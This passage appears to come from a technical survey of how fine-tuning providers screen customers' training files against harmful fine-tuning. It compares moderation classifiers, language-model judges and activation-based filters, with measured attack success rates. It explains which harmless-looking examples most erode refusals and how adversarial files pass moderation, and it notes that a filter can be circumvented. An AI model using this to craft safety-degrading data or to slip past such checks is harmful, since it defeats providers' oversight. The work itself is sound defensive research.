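Other defences have held up less consistently. One called Booster kept Llama 3 at 5.9% with 10% harmful data in the maths experiment, but the rate rose to 65.1% with 30% harmful data. In *Safety Anchor*, Llama 3.1 reached 59.4% with Booster and only 5% harmful data. Entesari and Fazlyab found that Booster did worse than no defence on Qwen3.5 at every harmful fraction they tried. Their method, which corrects each update that would damage too many safety examples, kept the rate between 31.1% and 34.0%, just below the model's starting rate, but it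 roughly doubles the time each training step takes.

Defences often fail when training runs long. Lu and colleagues found that the existing defences they tested exceeded 30% within ten passes through the data, while theirs stayed below that level for 50. Filtering the file can also help when the harmful fraction is very high. In *GradShield* (2026), ordinary training on a file with 90% harmful data gave an attack success rate of 97%, and two rounds of filtering reduced it to 25%.

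### When the harmful fraction is zero

Qi and colleagues also trained both models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular datasets of everyday instructions and helpful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. For Llama 2, the rates rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions.)

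This is much less damage than ten harmful examples did, and it varied by subject. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, so a safety test with few questions on those subjects would understate the problem. Adding 250 refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 didn't lower it further (22.1%).

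Newer models can lose far more of their safety training. Guo and colleagues safety-trained Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The model then answered none of their harmful test requests. After further training on 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset, it answered 67.0% of the harmful requests. After 5,000 examples, it answered only slightly more, 67.9%.

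Other harmless files do very little. In the maths experiment, Ham and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.2% when the file contained no harmful data. Yet *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the first half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's layers, the gradients of both maths problems and harmful examples pushed the weights, on average, in the opposite direction to safety training. The direction of the push evidently does not determine how much safety a model loses, so a provider also needs to estimate its strength. Providers can attempt this for individual examples with methods that compare activations or gradients.

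## Content classifiers and language-model judges

The cheapest way to screen a file is to examine only its text and ignore the model that will train on it. A content classifier checks the text against categories of harm that its developer fixed in advance, while a language-model judge can apply any rules the provider writes. In recent tests, both caught roughly 70% to 99% of openly harmful English text, with false positive rates between 1% and 11%. They are much worse at finding safety-degrading data because its wording contains few signs of harm.

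### From an example to a decision on the file

OpenAI said in 2023 that its moderation API was part of its fine-tuning check. It built the current moderation model on GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. The model gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists three categories for self-harm and two each for harassment, hate, illicit advice, sexual content and violence. For harassment, hate and illicit advice, the second category covers the threatening or violent form.

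A threshold then turns the scores into flags. OpenAI applies its own thresholds, which it doesn't publish, and returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the whole text. Developers can also set their own thresholds. The Mozilla.ai guide *OpenAI Moderation* describes rejecting a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a chosen value.

To screen a training file, a provider needs a further rule that turns flagged examples into a decision. A simple version is:

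flag example i if s(i, c) > t(c) for any category c

reject the file if the number of flagged examples > k

where s(i, c) is the example's score in category c, t(c) is the threshold for that category, and k is the number of flags the provider tolerates. The provider could also set the limit as a share of the file. Because a high score in any one category is enough for a flag, false positives add up. If each of 13 categories wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless text, together they could flag up to 6.5%.

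OpenAI warns in its current guide that developers may have to recalibrate these thresholds because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. It also advises them to treat scores as signals for their own policy, for example to send a case to human review, rather than as automatic decisions to block.

Llama Guard is the best-known open alternative. The latest version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It is a language model that Meta trained to write "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories the text violates. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists 14 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and specialised advice.

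Llama Guard's written verdict contains no score, but a provider that runs it can use the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as one. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of safety classifiers in professional domains, notes that two commercial services, Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, do not expose confidence scores. Outside researchers can therefore measure those services only at the settings the vendors offer.

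### Scoring the prompt, the response or both

A training example with a harmful prompt can be dangerous, useful or irrelevant to safety, depending on the response. A compliant response teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. A refusal helps to preserve safety training, as Qi and colleagues found when they added refusals to harmful fine-tuning files. If the response is only a label such as "threat", the customer is probably building a classifier.

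A check that scores only prompts would treat all three examples alike. Scoring only the response would avoid that mistake but could miss a short answer that is harmful only given the question. It is more sensible to score the response in the context of the prompt. Llama Guard does this when it receives both texts, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* guide.

OpenAI's API can return separate results for a prompt and the model's response, but OpenAI warns that a refusal may still trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. A provider that automatically drops every flagged example could therefore remove some of the refusals that protect the model.

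### What a written rubric adds

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete rubric for its judge, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The judge read both the prompt and the response, then gave each example a whole-number score from 0, for text suitable for any audience, to 5, for material such as violent threats or promotion of illegal acts. Brief mentions of weapons or crimes scored 3. The judge had to use the highest level that applied, without adding up smaller faults, and give a short reason.

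A provider can change a language-model judge's written policy by editing a paragraph, whereas adding a category to a classifier usually requires new training data. The provider can also instruct the judge to consider the purpose of the text, or to ignore harmful prompts that receive refusals. The judge's stated reason helps a human reviewer check the verdict, although it may not reflect how the model reached it.

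A language-model judge will apply a rubric even if it is badly chosen. Reddy and colleagues took their rubric from earlier work on data safety, and it measures suitability for a general audience. Mild swearing therefore raises the score, though swearing has little obvious connection to whether a model will later refuse harmful requests.

Filtering with the judge removed 20% of Tulu 3, an open dataset of about 940,000 examples that includes a good deal of safety material. It removed 44% of one safety-related part, 33% of another, and between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three sets of maths problems. The nearly equal shares suggest that the filter picked the maths problems at random, since it broke ties at random and most harmless examples probably tied at 0. If so, the judge scored only about 5% of the dataset above 0, and the filter chose the rest of the 20% at random. That would help explain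 why the filtering barely changed how often an automated attack succeeded against three small models.

Judges can use more compute than classifiers, but the difference depends mainly on how much text they write. Reddy and colleagues put the compute for the backward pass of training at about twice that of the forward pass, which reads the text. A judge the same size as the customer's model can therefore read an example with about a third of the compute needed to train on it once. The compute rises quickly if the judge writes a long argument before each verdict.

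Reasoning before giving a label may not help much with openly harmful content. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a classifier with 2 billion weights that produced only a label averaged 77.3 on tests of harmful responses, while a model with 3 billion weights that reasoned first averaged 76.6. The reasoning models led narrowly on three smaller test sets. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) recommends Llama Guard and OpenAI's API for routine use, and a judge built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model where accuracy matters more than cost.

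### Measured accuracy on openly harmful text

The best published figures come from quite different tests. Meta measured Llama Guard 4 on its own collection of model responses, and NVIDIA reproduces the results. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* includes a test of OpenAI's moderation API on undisguised harmful and harmless samples. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) gives error rates for a moderation model that filters customers' fine-tuning data.

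The most recent comparison, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), tested three classifiers and one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy. Karne set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats, then tested them on 647 harmful requests in several wordings. The table below gives results for a direct wording and a blunter one.

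| Source | Check | Text scored | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Llama Guard 4 | English responses | 69% | 11% |
| NVIDIA | Llama Guard 4 | Responses in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* | OpenAI moderation API | Undisguised samples | 77% | 5% |
| *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* | A moderation model | Fine-tuning data | 92.3% | 3.6% |
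| Karne | Llama Guard 3 | Prompts, direct / blunt | 77% / 94% | 1% |
| Karne | Qwen3Guard | Prompts, direct / blunt | 89% / 99% | 1% |
| Karne | WildGuard | Prompts, direct / blunt | 88% / 99% | 1% |
| Karne | gpt-oss-safeguard | Prompts, direct / blunt | 74% / 76% | 1% |

Llama Guard 4 looks worse than its predecessor here, but it did slightly better when Meta ran both on the same English test. Meta's test weights 13 categories equally, and some of them, such as defamation and false claims about elections, require factual knowledge that a small model may lack. Karne's requests were also plainer than much of what a model writes in a response.

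Blunter wording barely increased how much the judge caught, but the classifiers caught a good deal more. All four checks caught less when the same requests were worded less openly, though the judge then caught the most. This suggests that the classifiers rely more on explicit language than the judge does. Karne also took a majority vote over three runs of the judge, which is a sensible precaution if a provider's judge might otherwise accept a file one day and reject it the next.

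OpenAI's June 2026 document reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of its moderation model, but not the model's detection or false positive rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A perfect classifier scores 1, but guessing scores roughly the share of harmful items in the test set, so readers cannot convert the scores into rates for a customer's file.

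Some categories were harder for the model than others. It scored 0.950 on sexual content and 0.875 on violence, but 0.747 on illicit advice and 0.673 on instructions for self-harm. The lower scores are a problem for a fine-tuning service because dangerous instructions are among the things that safety training teaches a model to refuse. However, the categories may have contained different shares of harmful items, and OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024.

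### From chat benchmarks to training files

Most of these tests use chat prompts or single responses, so they are only a rough guide to training files. Scores also vary widely with the source of the harmful text, even when the harmless text stays the same. Ham and colleagues combined one set of harmless prompts with harmful prompts from different sources and calculated each model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. Llama Guard 3 scored 88.7% with harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, 64.1% with those from BeaverTails and 57.0% with those from Toxic-chat. OpenAI's moderation model scored 74.7%, 67.8% and 44.4% with the same three sources.

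BeaverTails also supplied the harmful examples in their fine-tuning files. For that experiment, they trained Llama Guard 3 on separate BeaverTails examples and harmless instructions, then used it to filter files of maths problems mixed with harmful data.

| Harmful fraction before filtering | Attack success rate without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.2% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 1.5% |
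| 50% | 71.3% | 1.5% |

Accuracy on the customer's maths task rose slightly at every harmful fraction. This is the best case for a classifier, because the harmful examples were undisguised and resembled its training data. Still, a provider that trains its classifier on the harmful material it expects to see may do much better than the scores of off-the-shelf classifiers suggest.

The false positive rate also depends on the type of data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested HERALD, a moderator that reads a model's activations, on seven sets of harmless prompts. HERALD wrongly flagged between 3% and 6% of Alpaca's everyday instructions, depending on the underlying model, but none of the code prompts or school maths problems. Text classifiers work differently, but there is no reason to expect their errors to be even across subjects either.

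A classifier's false positive rate on a benchmark is an average over many subjects, but a customer's file often covers only one. A classifier with a 1% false positive rate on general chat could flag almost nothing in a file of invoices and hundreds of harmless examples in a file of crime reports. A provider should therefore measure the rate separately for the main kinds of files it receives.

### The moderation check by Egler and colleagues

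Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation model on the eight adversarial datasets they used to test their auditing agent. It flagged no examples in most of the datasets, although training on each one had produced a model that gave harmful responses under suitable testing. The researchers deliberately chose datasets whose individual examples looked harmless, so the result shows that such files can pass moderation, but not how common they are among the harmful files customers upload.

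Two of the datasets did produce many flags, but for the wrong reason. The researchers had adapted both from HelpSteer, a public NVIDIA dataset of prompts and responses, and the moderation model flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer itself. One flagged example included a passage about death and why people fear it.

The flags did not help find the adversarial data. One of the two files contained 10 adversarial examples and 990 examples from HelpSteer, and none of the 10 were flagged.

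Rejecting datasets with too many flags would have been worse than no screening on this collection. Egler and colleagues also used HelpSteer as one of their harmless datasets, and a 5% limit, for example, would have rejected it and accepted most of the adversarial files. They reported flags only at OpenAI's thresholds. Lower thresholds might have caught some of the adversarial examples, but would also have flagged more of HelpSteer.

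### Why reading the text is not enough

A classifier estimates whether a text is harmful to read or act on, but a provider needs to know how training on that text will change a model. The answers to these two questions are similar when a prompt and response are openly harmful, so classifiers work reasonably well on such data, but the answers can be completely different for other data.

The score s(i, c) depends on the example and the category, but not on the model's weights or the training method. Guo and colleagues got very different results from one harmless file by changing only the training method, but any given classifier would have given the file the same score both times.

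Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, also point out that developers designed Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation API to flag clearly harmful content, not harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training. Better classifiers would probably not fix this if the damage comes from a general rise in compliance, as Zhang and colleagues concluded. A polite, correct answer to an ordinary question can contribute to that rise but contains nothing for a content classifier to flag.

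One result from Ham and colleagues may show this limit. They repeated the filtering experiment with different harmless data in the file. With maths, film reviews or news articles, the model trained on the filtered file answered no more than 3.4% of harmful requests. With AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it answered 46.5%, compared with 23.7% without filtering. The remaining instructions may have weakened the model's refusals by themselves. But task accuracy also rose from 32.7% to 67.9%, and filtering out a tenth of the data seems unlikely to explain so large a change. The two runs may have differed in some other way, and the paper reports no repeat runs for this dataset.

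A judge could in principle do better, because a provider can ask it directly whether an example is likely to weaken refusals. The judge would then have to predict the result of a training run from the text alone. Reddy and colleagues did not ask for such a prediction in their rubric, so their result does not show whether a judge could make one.

### False positives and the cost of a lower threshold

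The categories make some legitimate files difficult to accept. Llama Guard 4 has a category for responses that contain specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which a hospital or law firm might want its model to produce. The rubric used by Reddy and colleagues gives 2 points to mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer, and 4 to detailed advice that could lead to harm. An accurate answer about drug doses could easily score 4.

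Security data has a similar problem. Llama Guard lists hacking among non-violent crimes, and a course for defenders has to explain how attacks work. OpenAI gives the phrase "how to shoplift" as an example of illicit content, so a question about a crime may trigger a flag regardless of the response. Moderation datasets are even harder to screen because harmful text is their subject, which helps explain why customers' complaints so often involve people building classifiers.

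Some errors depend more on the people a file mentions than on its purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may be biased against certain demographic groups, because the same sentence can get a different score when it names a different group. To reduce this bias, the company added 69,000 artificial examples to an earlier version's training data, which raised that version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 on the same measure, where 1 is perfect.

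A lower threshold makes all these errors more common. Karne lowered the thresholds for the classifiers and the judge until they flagged 10% of harmless chat prompts instead of 1%. On average, they still missed more than a third of the requests that Karne considers most important, those the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more mildly.

A provider can try to subtract the flags it expects from harmless text, but this works only if it knows the false positive rate for that kind of file. For example, OpenAI's API flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer. If a provider corrected that figure using the rates measured for the API, 77% detection and 5% false positives, it would estimate that about 8% of HelpSteer is harmful.

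Combining several checks helps less than one might expect. Karne tested every pair of seven monitors, including some that read the model's activations. At a combined false positive rate of 1%, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it never beat the best single monitor, and averaging the two scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs. The monitors tended to miss the same requests, so a second one often added false positives without catching much more.

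Better training data can improve a classifier without simply moving its threshold, but changes to the data can easily trade one kind of error for another. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in a wider range of wordings, and its detection rate rose from 24% to 89% on requests the model would answer. When Karne added harmless prompts that sound dangerous to reduce false positives, the improvement on other benchmarks disappeared because the classifier learned to discount indirect wording.

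For specialist customers, changing the rules may work better than changing the threshold. A provider could switch off the specialised-advice category for a hospital but keep the weapons category, or tell a judge that a file is meant to train a moderation model and ask whether the responses are only labels. It would first have to confirm the customer's identity and purpose, because a hostile customer could falsely claim to be a hospital.

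## Comparing examples by embeddings and activations

A provider can run each example in a customer's file through the model it is about to train and record the activations. It can then rank the examples by how similar their activations are to those of known harmful examples, and drop the highest-ranked ones. These rankings are good at finding the examples that do the most damage, including examples with no harmful content. But dropping them protects the model less than one might expect, and hardly helps with some kinds of data.

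### Similarity to known harmful examples

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a whole text. One way to get an embedding is to run the text through a language model and keep the activations at the last word. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

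He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tried the simplest version of this comparison. They used keywords to remove openly harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca, then selected the 100 remaining examples whose embeddings were most similar to those of ten harmful examples about illegal activities. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 71.0% of harmful test requests after training on those 100, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. The method did less well on Dolly, where the selected examples gave an attack success rate of 31.8%, compared with 8.2% for random examples and 44.8% for the whole dataset.

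One weakness of this approach is that a text's embedding also reflects its topic. Suppose each vector has only three numbers: how much the text concerns burglary, how much it concerns cooking, and whether the response complies (positive) or refuses (negative).

| Example | Vector | Similarity to harmful reference | Similarity to safe reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reference: helps with a burglary | (4, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
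| Safe reference: refuses to help | (4, 0, −1) | 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| Recipe for soup | (0, 4, 1) | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Every vector here has length √17, so the similarity between the two references is (16 − 1)/17, or 0.88. The refusal looks almost as dangerous as the harmful answer when judged only by similarity to the harmful reference, even though training on the refusal would help protect the model. Subtracting the similarity to the safe reference cancels out the subject and leaves only compliance, which moves the refusal to the bottom of the ranking.

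The soup recipe now gets the same score as the burglary answer, because the score no longer depends on what the response complies with. Real activations are much less tidy, but the example shows why a two-sided score suits safety-degrading data and why a provider would still want a content classifier for openly harmful text.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in a paper also titled *DataShield*, which uses a different method from that of Zhang and colleagues. They removed 20% of Dolly, trained models on the rest, and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. When they removed the examples most similar to unsafe references, Qwen3 4B answered 37.8% of the requests, compared with 27.2% when they removed a random 20% and 34.6% when they removed nothing. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern, while Phi-3 Medium answered slightly fewer requests than with random removal.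 When they also compared each example with safe references, the three models answered 7.6%, 5.5% and 19.1%.

### How LARF scores an example

LARF (Layer-Aware Representation Filtering), a method by Li and colleagues, is based on a two-sided score. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), and LARF first finds the layer that most influences refusals.

For this search, the researchers used 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time, which an over-cautious model may refuse. They strengthened and weakened the weights of one layer at a time, by 10% and then by 20%, and counted the refusals. The sensitivity of layer l is

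k(l) = the larger, over α = 0.1 and 0.2, of [R(1 + α) − R(1 − α)] / α

where R(1 + α) is the number of refusals when the layer's weights are multiplied by 1 + α. In Llama 3, layer 13 had the highest sensitivity, 370. That corresponds to 37 extra refusals at α = 0.1, or 74 at α = 0.2.

The second step needs reference examples. Li and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions, five from each of 20 categories, and paired each with both a harmful answer and a refusal. They recorded the chosen layer's activations at the end of each text and averaged them into one unsafe vector and one safe vector. The score of a customer's example x is then

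score(x) = cos(r(x), r_unsafe) − cos(r(x), r_safe)

where r(x) is the example's own activation vector. A higher score means a greater expected danger to the model's refusals.

Scoring requires only one pass through the model per example and no training. Filtering all of Alpaca with Llama 3.1 8B took half an hour on a single GPU. The choice of layer also seems to matter. The researchers ranked Alpaca separately with each layer from 11 to 31 and trained Llama 3 on the top 1,000 examples from each ranking. The examples selected using layer 13 were the most damaging.

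One layer may not be enough for a service with customers in many languages. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Llama 3.1 with harmful requests in 18 languages. Layer 8 had a strong influence in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. Their filter, MMSAFE, adds the score from one shared layer to the average score from layers chosen for the example's language.

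### DataShield and the compliance direction

Zhang and colleagues based DataShield on their finding that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant without stopping it from recognising harm. To separate compliance from harm recognition, they measured one direction in the activations that distinguishes harmless prompts from harmful ones, and another that distinguishes compliant responses from refusals. These directions were almost at right angles in the model's middle layers, so a model can become more compliant with little change in how it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

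Training Llama 3 on harmless data changed its activations on harmful requests. Their position along the harmfulness direction barely moved, while their position along the compliance direction rose much more. A provider that tested only whether the trained model could recognise harmful requests would therefore miss the damage.

DataShield's compliance direction comes from 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. At each layer l,

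v(l) = average activations for the harmful answers − average activations for the refusals

To choose a layer, DataShield calculates how well this direction separates the two groups:

separation(l) = B / (B + W)

where B is the spread between the groups' averages along v(l), and W is the spread within the groups. A value near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups. This replaces LARF's repeated scaling of weights, and the two methods end up in almost the same place. DataShield selected layer 14 for both Llama models and layer 19 for Qwen2.5, while LARF selected 13 and 18. They may even be reading the same activations under different numbers, because LARF uses the output of its chosen layer.

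The score for each training example is its shift along the compliance direction:

shift(x) = [h(customer's response) − h(model's own response)] · v

where h is the average of the activations over a response and v has been scaled to length 1. The subtraction matters because the original model may already give a very compliant answer to the same prompt, in which case the customer's example asks for little change.

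Generating the model's own response to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the activations at the last word of the prompt instead. Zhang and colleagues checked this shortcut on several datasets and found a correlation above 0.9 between the average shift and GPT-4's ratings of compliance. Because the check compared averages for whole datasets, many made up entirely of acceptances or refusals, it is weaker evidence that the shortcut ranks individual examples correctly within an ordinary file.

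*Persona Vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025, uses nearly the same calculation for other kinds of behaviour. The researchers start with a written description of a trait, such as malice, flattery or making up facts. They prompt a model to display the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference in average activations as the trait's direction. Before any training, they measure the difference in activations between each training response and the model's own response, and project it onto that direction. The size of the projection predicted how far training would move the model towards the trait, and the method also flagged some examples that a language-model judge had missed. This could help a provider find data that causes emergent misalignment, but the provider has to name each trait in advance and compute a separate direction for it.

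### Training on the worst examples

One way to test a ranking is to train a model only on the top-ranked examples. Li and colleagues did this with the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF scored as most dangerous. Llama 3.1's attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples. When the examples came from Dolly, the rate reached 85%, compared with 51% for random examples.

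After training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 answered none of the HarmBench requests, so it was safer than before fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with DataShield. Llama 3 reached 51.5% on HarmBench after training on DataShield's top 1,000 Alpaca examples and 32% after LARF's. On Qwen2.5 the two were about level, at 23.5% and 24.5%. (The two papers disagree about the starting points. Li and colleagues give 3.5% for Llama 3.1 and 9.5% for Llama 3, and Zhang and colleagues give the same two figures the other way round, so one of them may have swapped the labels.)

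The comparison also included Llama Guard 3, which ranked the examples by its estimated probability that each was unsafe. On Dolly, training on its top 1,000 examples damaged two of the three models about as much as training on LARF's. This is surprising because a safety classifier should flag little in a harmless dataset, though Dolly does contain some mildly bad advice, such as how to fake an illness to skip school. Llama Guard was much worse at finding safe examples. Llama 3 answered 54.5% of HarmBench requests after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard ranked safest, compared with 3.5% for LARF's safest and 0% for DataShield's.

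High-scoring examples have a recognisable form. Of LARF's top 1,000 Alpaca examples for Llama 3.1, 872 had responses written as lists, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the dataset. Their responses averaged 349 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 138 for the dataset and 48 for the bottom 1,000. In Dolly, DataShield gave high scores to brainstorming and open questions, and low scores to classification and to questions answered from a supplied passage.

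Li and colleagues suggest that long lists disrupt a model's habit of giving short refusals. The result may also be partly due to the amount of training text, since a thousand long responses contain more text than a thousand short ones and neither team matched its random examples for length. Because of this pattern, a filter could remove the detailed answers that a customer most wants the model to learn.

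### Removing the flagged examples

Li and colleagues took files of 10,000 examples from three specialist datasets, removed either the 2,000 examples with the highest LARF scores or 2,000 random ones, and trained models on the rest. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen because fine-tuned models often answer them. In each pair, the first figure is for random removal and the second is for LARF.

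| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28% → 22% | 14.5% → 10.25% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
| Medical questions | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.5% |
| Maths | 18.75% → 18% | 14.5% → 14.5% | 26.25% → 25.5% |

LARF never did worse than random removal, and performance on the specialist tasks barely changed. But the gains were at most six percentage points. For Llama 3 with medical data, the improvement was about two requests in 400.

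These results are compatible with the dramatic ones from the top 1,000. Training on the worst examples shows that the ranking can tell them apart from average ones, but removing them helps only if the remaining 8,000 examples do little damage by themselves.

Suppose that each of the 2,000 worst examples pushes the model towards compliance by 3 units, and each of the 8,000 others by 1 unit. A ranking that puts the worst 2,000 first is excellent. Removing them leaves a total push of 8,000 units, while removing 2,000 examples at random leaves 11,200. But if 1,000 units are enough to undo most of the model's refusals, training on either remaining set will undo them. Something like this can happen in practice. Guo and colleagues found that 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples did hardly more damage than 100.

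LARF also had less to find in the specialist datasets. Medical answers averaged only 54 tokens and almost none were lists, so the highest-scoring examples differed little from the rest. Code responses varied more, and removing examples helped more there. This doesn't explain every result, since Qwen2.5 improved by about five points on the medical data.

The researchers also trained the models differently in the two tests, applying LoRA to all linear layers in the top-1,000 test but to only two sets of attention weights in the removal test. Training fewer weights probably did less damage, which left less for removal to prevent. Llama 3.1 may have suffered almost no damage, because its rates after random removal were close to the 13.25% measured before fine-tuning, though a different judge produced that figure.

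Filtering did much more for general instruction data. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly, and removed the top 20% from each. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4:

| Model | Data | Before fine-tuning | No filtering | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.75% | 79% | 62.5% | 60% |
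| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 50.25% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

In every row, models answered harmful requests least often after filtering with DataShield, but only Llama 3 trained on Alpaca ended up close to its original safety. All three models trained on Dolly still answered about half or more of the harmful requests. The unfiltered result for Qwen2.5 on Dolly needs some caution because the paper reports the same three benchmark scores for Llama 3 with another filter.

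Zhang and colleagues did not include random removal in this test, so some of the improvement may have come from training on less data. Wu and colleagues did include it, and on Dolly, removing a random 20% of examples lowered Gemma 2 27B's rate on HEx-PHI from 55.1% to 42.3%, a large effect for a filter that ignores the examples' content. LARF lowered it to 24.6% and their own method to 10.2%. For Phi-3 Medium, random removal made little difference (64.5% to 61.8%), while LARF and their method lowered the rate to 28.1% and 19.1%, respectively. Targeted removal can therefore prevent a lot of damage when the file is varied and the unfiltered damage is severe.

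Li, Song and colleagues went further and trained only on the 20% of examples with the lowest scores. Compared with a random 20%, the examples MMSAFE chose reduced harmful responses by an average of 53% to 68%, depending on the model. This again shows that the ranking works, but keeping only 20% of the examples isn't practical for most customers' files because it discards too much data.

### Choosing a threshold

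In their removal tests, LARF and both DataShields dropped a fixed 20% of each file. Using a fixed share makes the methods easy to compare, but it is a poor rule for a fine-tuning service. It would remove a fifth of a safe file, and if 40% of a file's examples were dangerous, it would leave at least half of them in. It also gives the provider no basis for accepting or rejecting a whole file, since every file has a top 20%.

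These studies also do not report a detection rate or false positive rate for safety-degrading data. Calculating those rates requires labeled examples, and nobody can label a harmless-looking example as dangerous without knowing how it affects training. A provider could still set a threshold using files from trusted customers whose trained models stayed safe. For instance, it could choose a score that only 1% of those examples exceed, then check how many examples in a new file exceed it. Scores depend on response length and task, so the provider would probably need separate thresholds for different kinds of files.

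Where labelled examples of openly harmful data exist, researchers have used them to set thresholds. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) expected harmful examples to lie unusually far from the centre of a file's embeddings. They found the direction in which the embeddings varied most, scored each example by its squared distance from the centre along that direction, and used 100 labelled examples to set the threshold. For a file of 3,000 examples, 900 of them harmful, their reported precision and detection rate imply that the method caught 530 harmful examples (59%) and wrongly flagged 452 harmless ones (about 22%). The AUROC was 0.69.

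These figures are much worse than those of most content classifiers on openly harmful English text, although the comparison is loose because the tests used different data. One reason may be that squaring the distance discards its sign, so an example equally far in the opposite direction scores just as high. Filtering still lowered the share of harmful responses from the trained Llama 2 model from 40.9% to 29.6%, while random removal lowered it to 37.5%. Using the true labels to remove every harmful example, as a perfect detector would, lowered it only to 32.0%.

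Ham and colleagues made a threshold easier to set by training a separate "teacher" model to score prompts. They trained it so that activations for harmful prompts align with a refusal direction and activations for harmless prompts point the opposite way, which lets a cosine threshold divide the two groups. But the score depends only on the prompt, so it cannot flag harmless prompts whose responses weaken safety training.

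### References, access and model size

All these methods depend on their reference examples. Ten harmful examples from one category were enough for He and colleagues, and LARF used 100 pairs, so collecting references in English takes little work. MMSAFE needed 800 safe and 800 unsafe examples in each of 18 languages. Li, Song and colleagues warn that gaps in the references could make the filter less reliable for languages with little data, and that someone who knows how the filter works may be able to get past it.

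LARF and DataShield require access to the model's activations, which the provider has but an outside auditor usually does not. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring examples with three other open models and averaging the results. Instead of a single average vector, they keep the 16 main directions of the safe references and the 16 of the unsafe ones, and measure how much of an example's activation vector lies in each set. The filtered data protected four models not used in the scoring. Scoring Dolly this way took about an hour, compared with more than two hours for LARF run on Gemma 2 27B itself.

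Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results for larger models are mixed. MMSAFE worked on Qwen3 32B, and Wu and colleagues had good results with Gemma 2 27B. Li and colleagues filtered medical data for three larger models and compared LARF with random selection. LARF clearly lowered the attack success rate only for Qwen2.5 72B, from 26.25% to 20.25%. The rate fell from 56.5% to 55.75% for Llama 3 70B and from 36.5% to 36% for Qwen2.5 32B.

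## Tracing harmful influence through gradients

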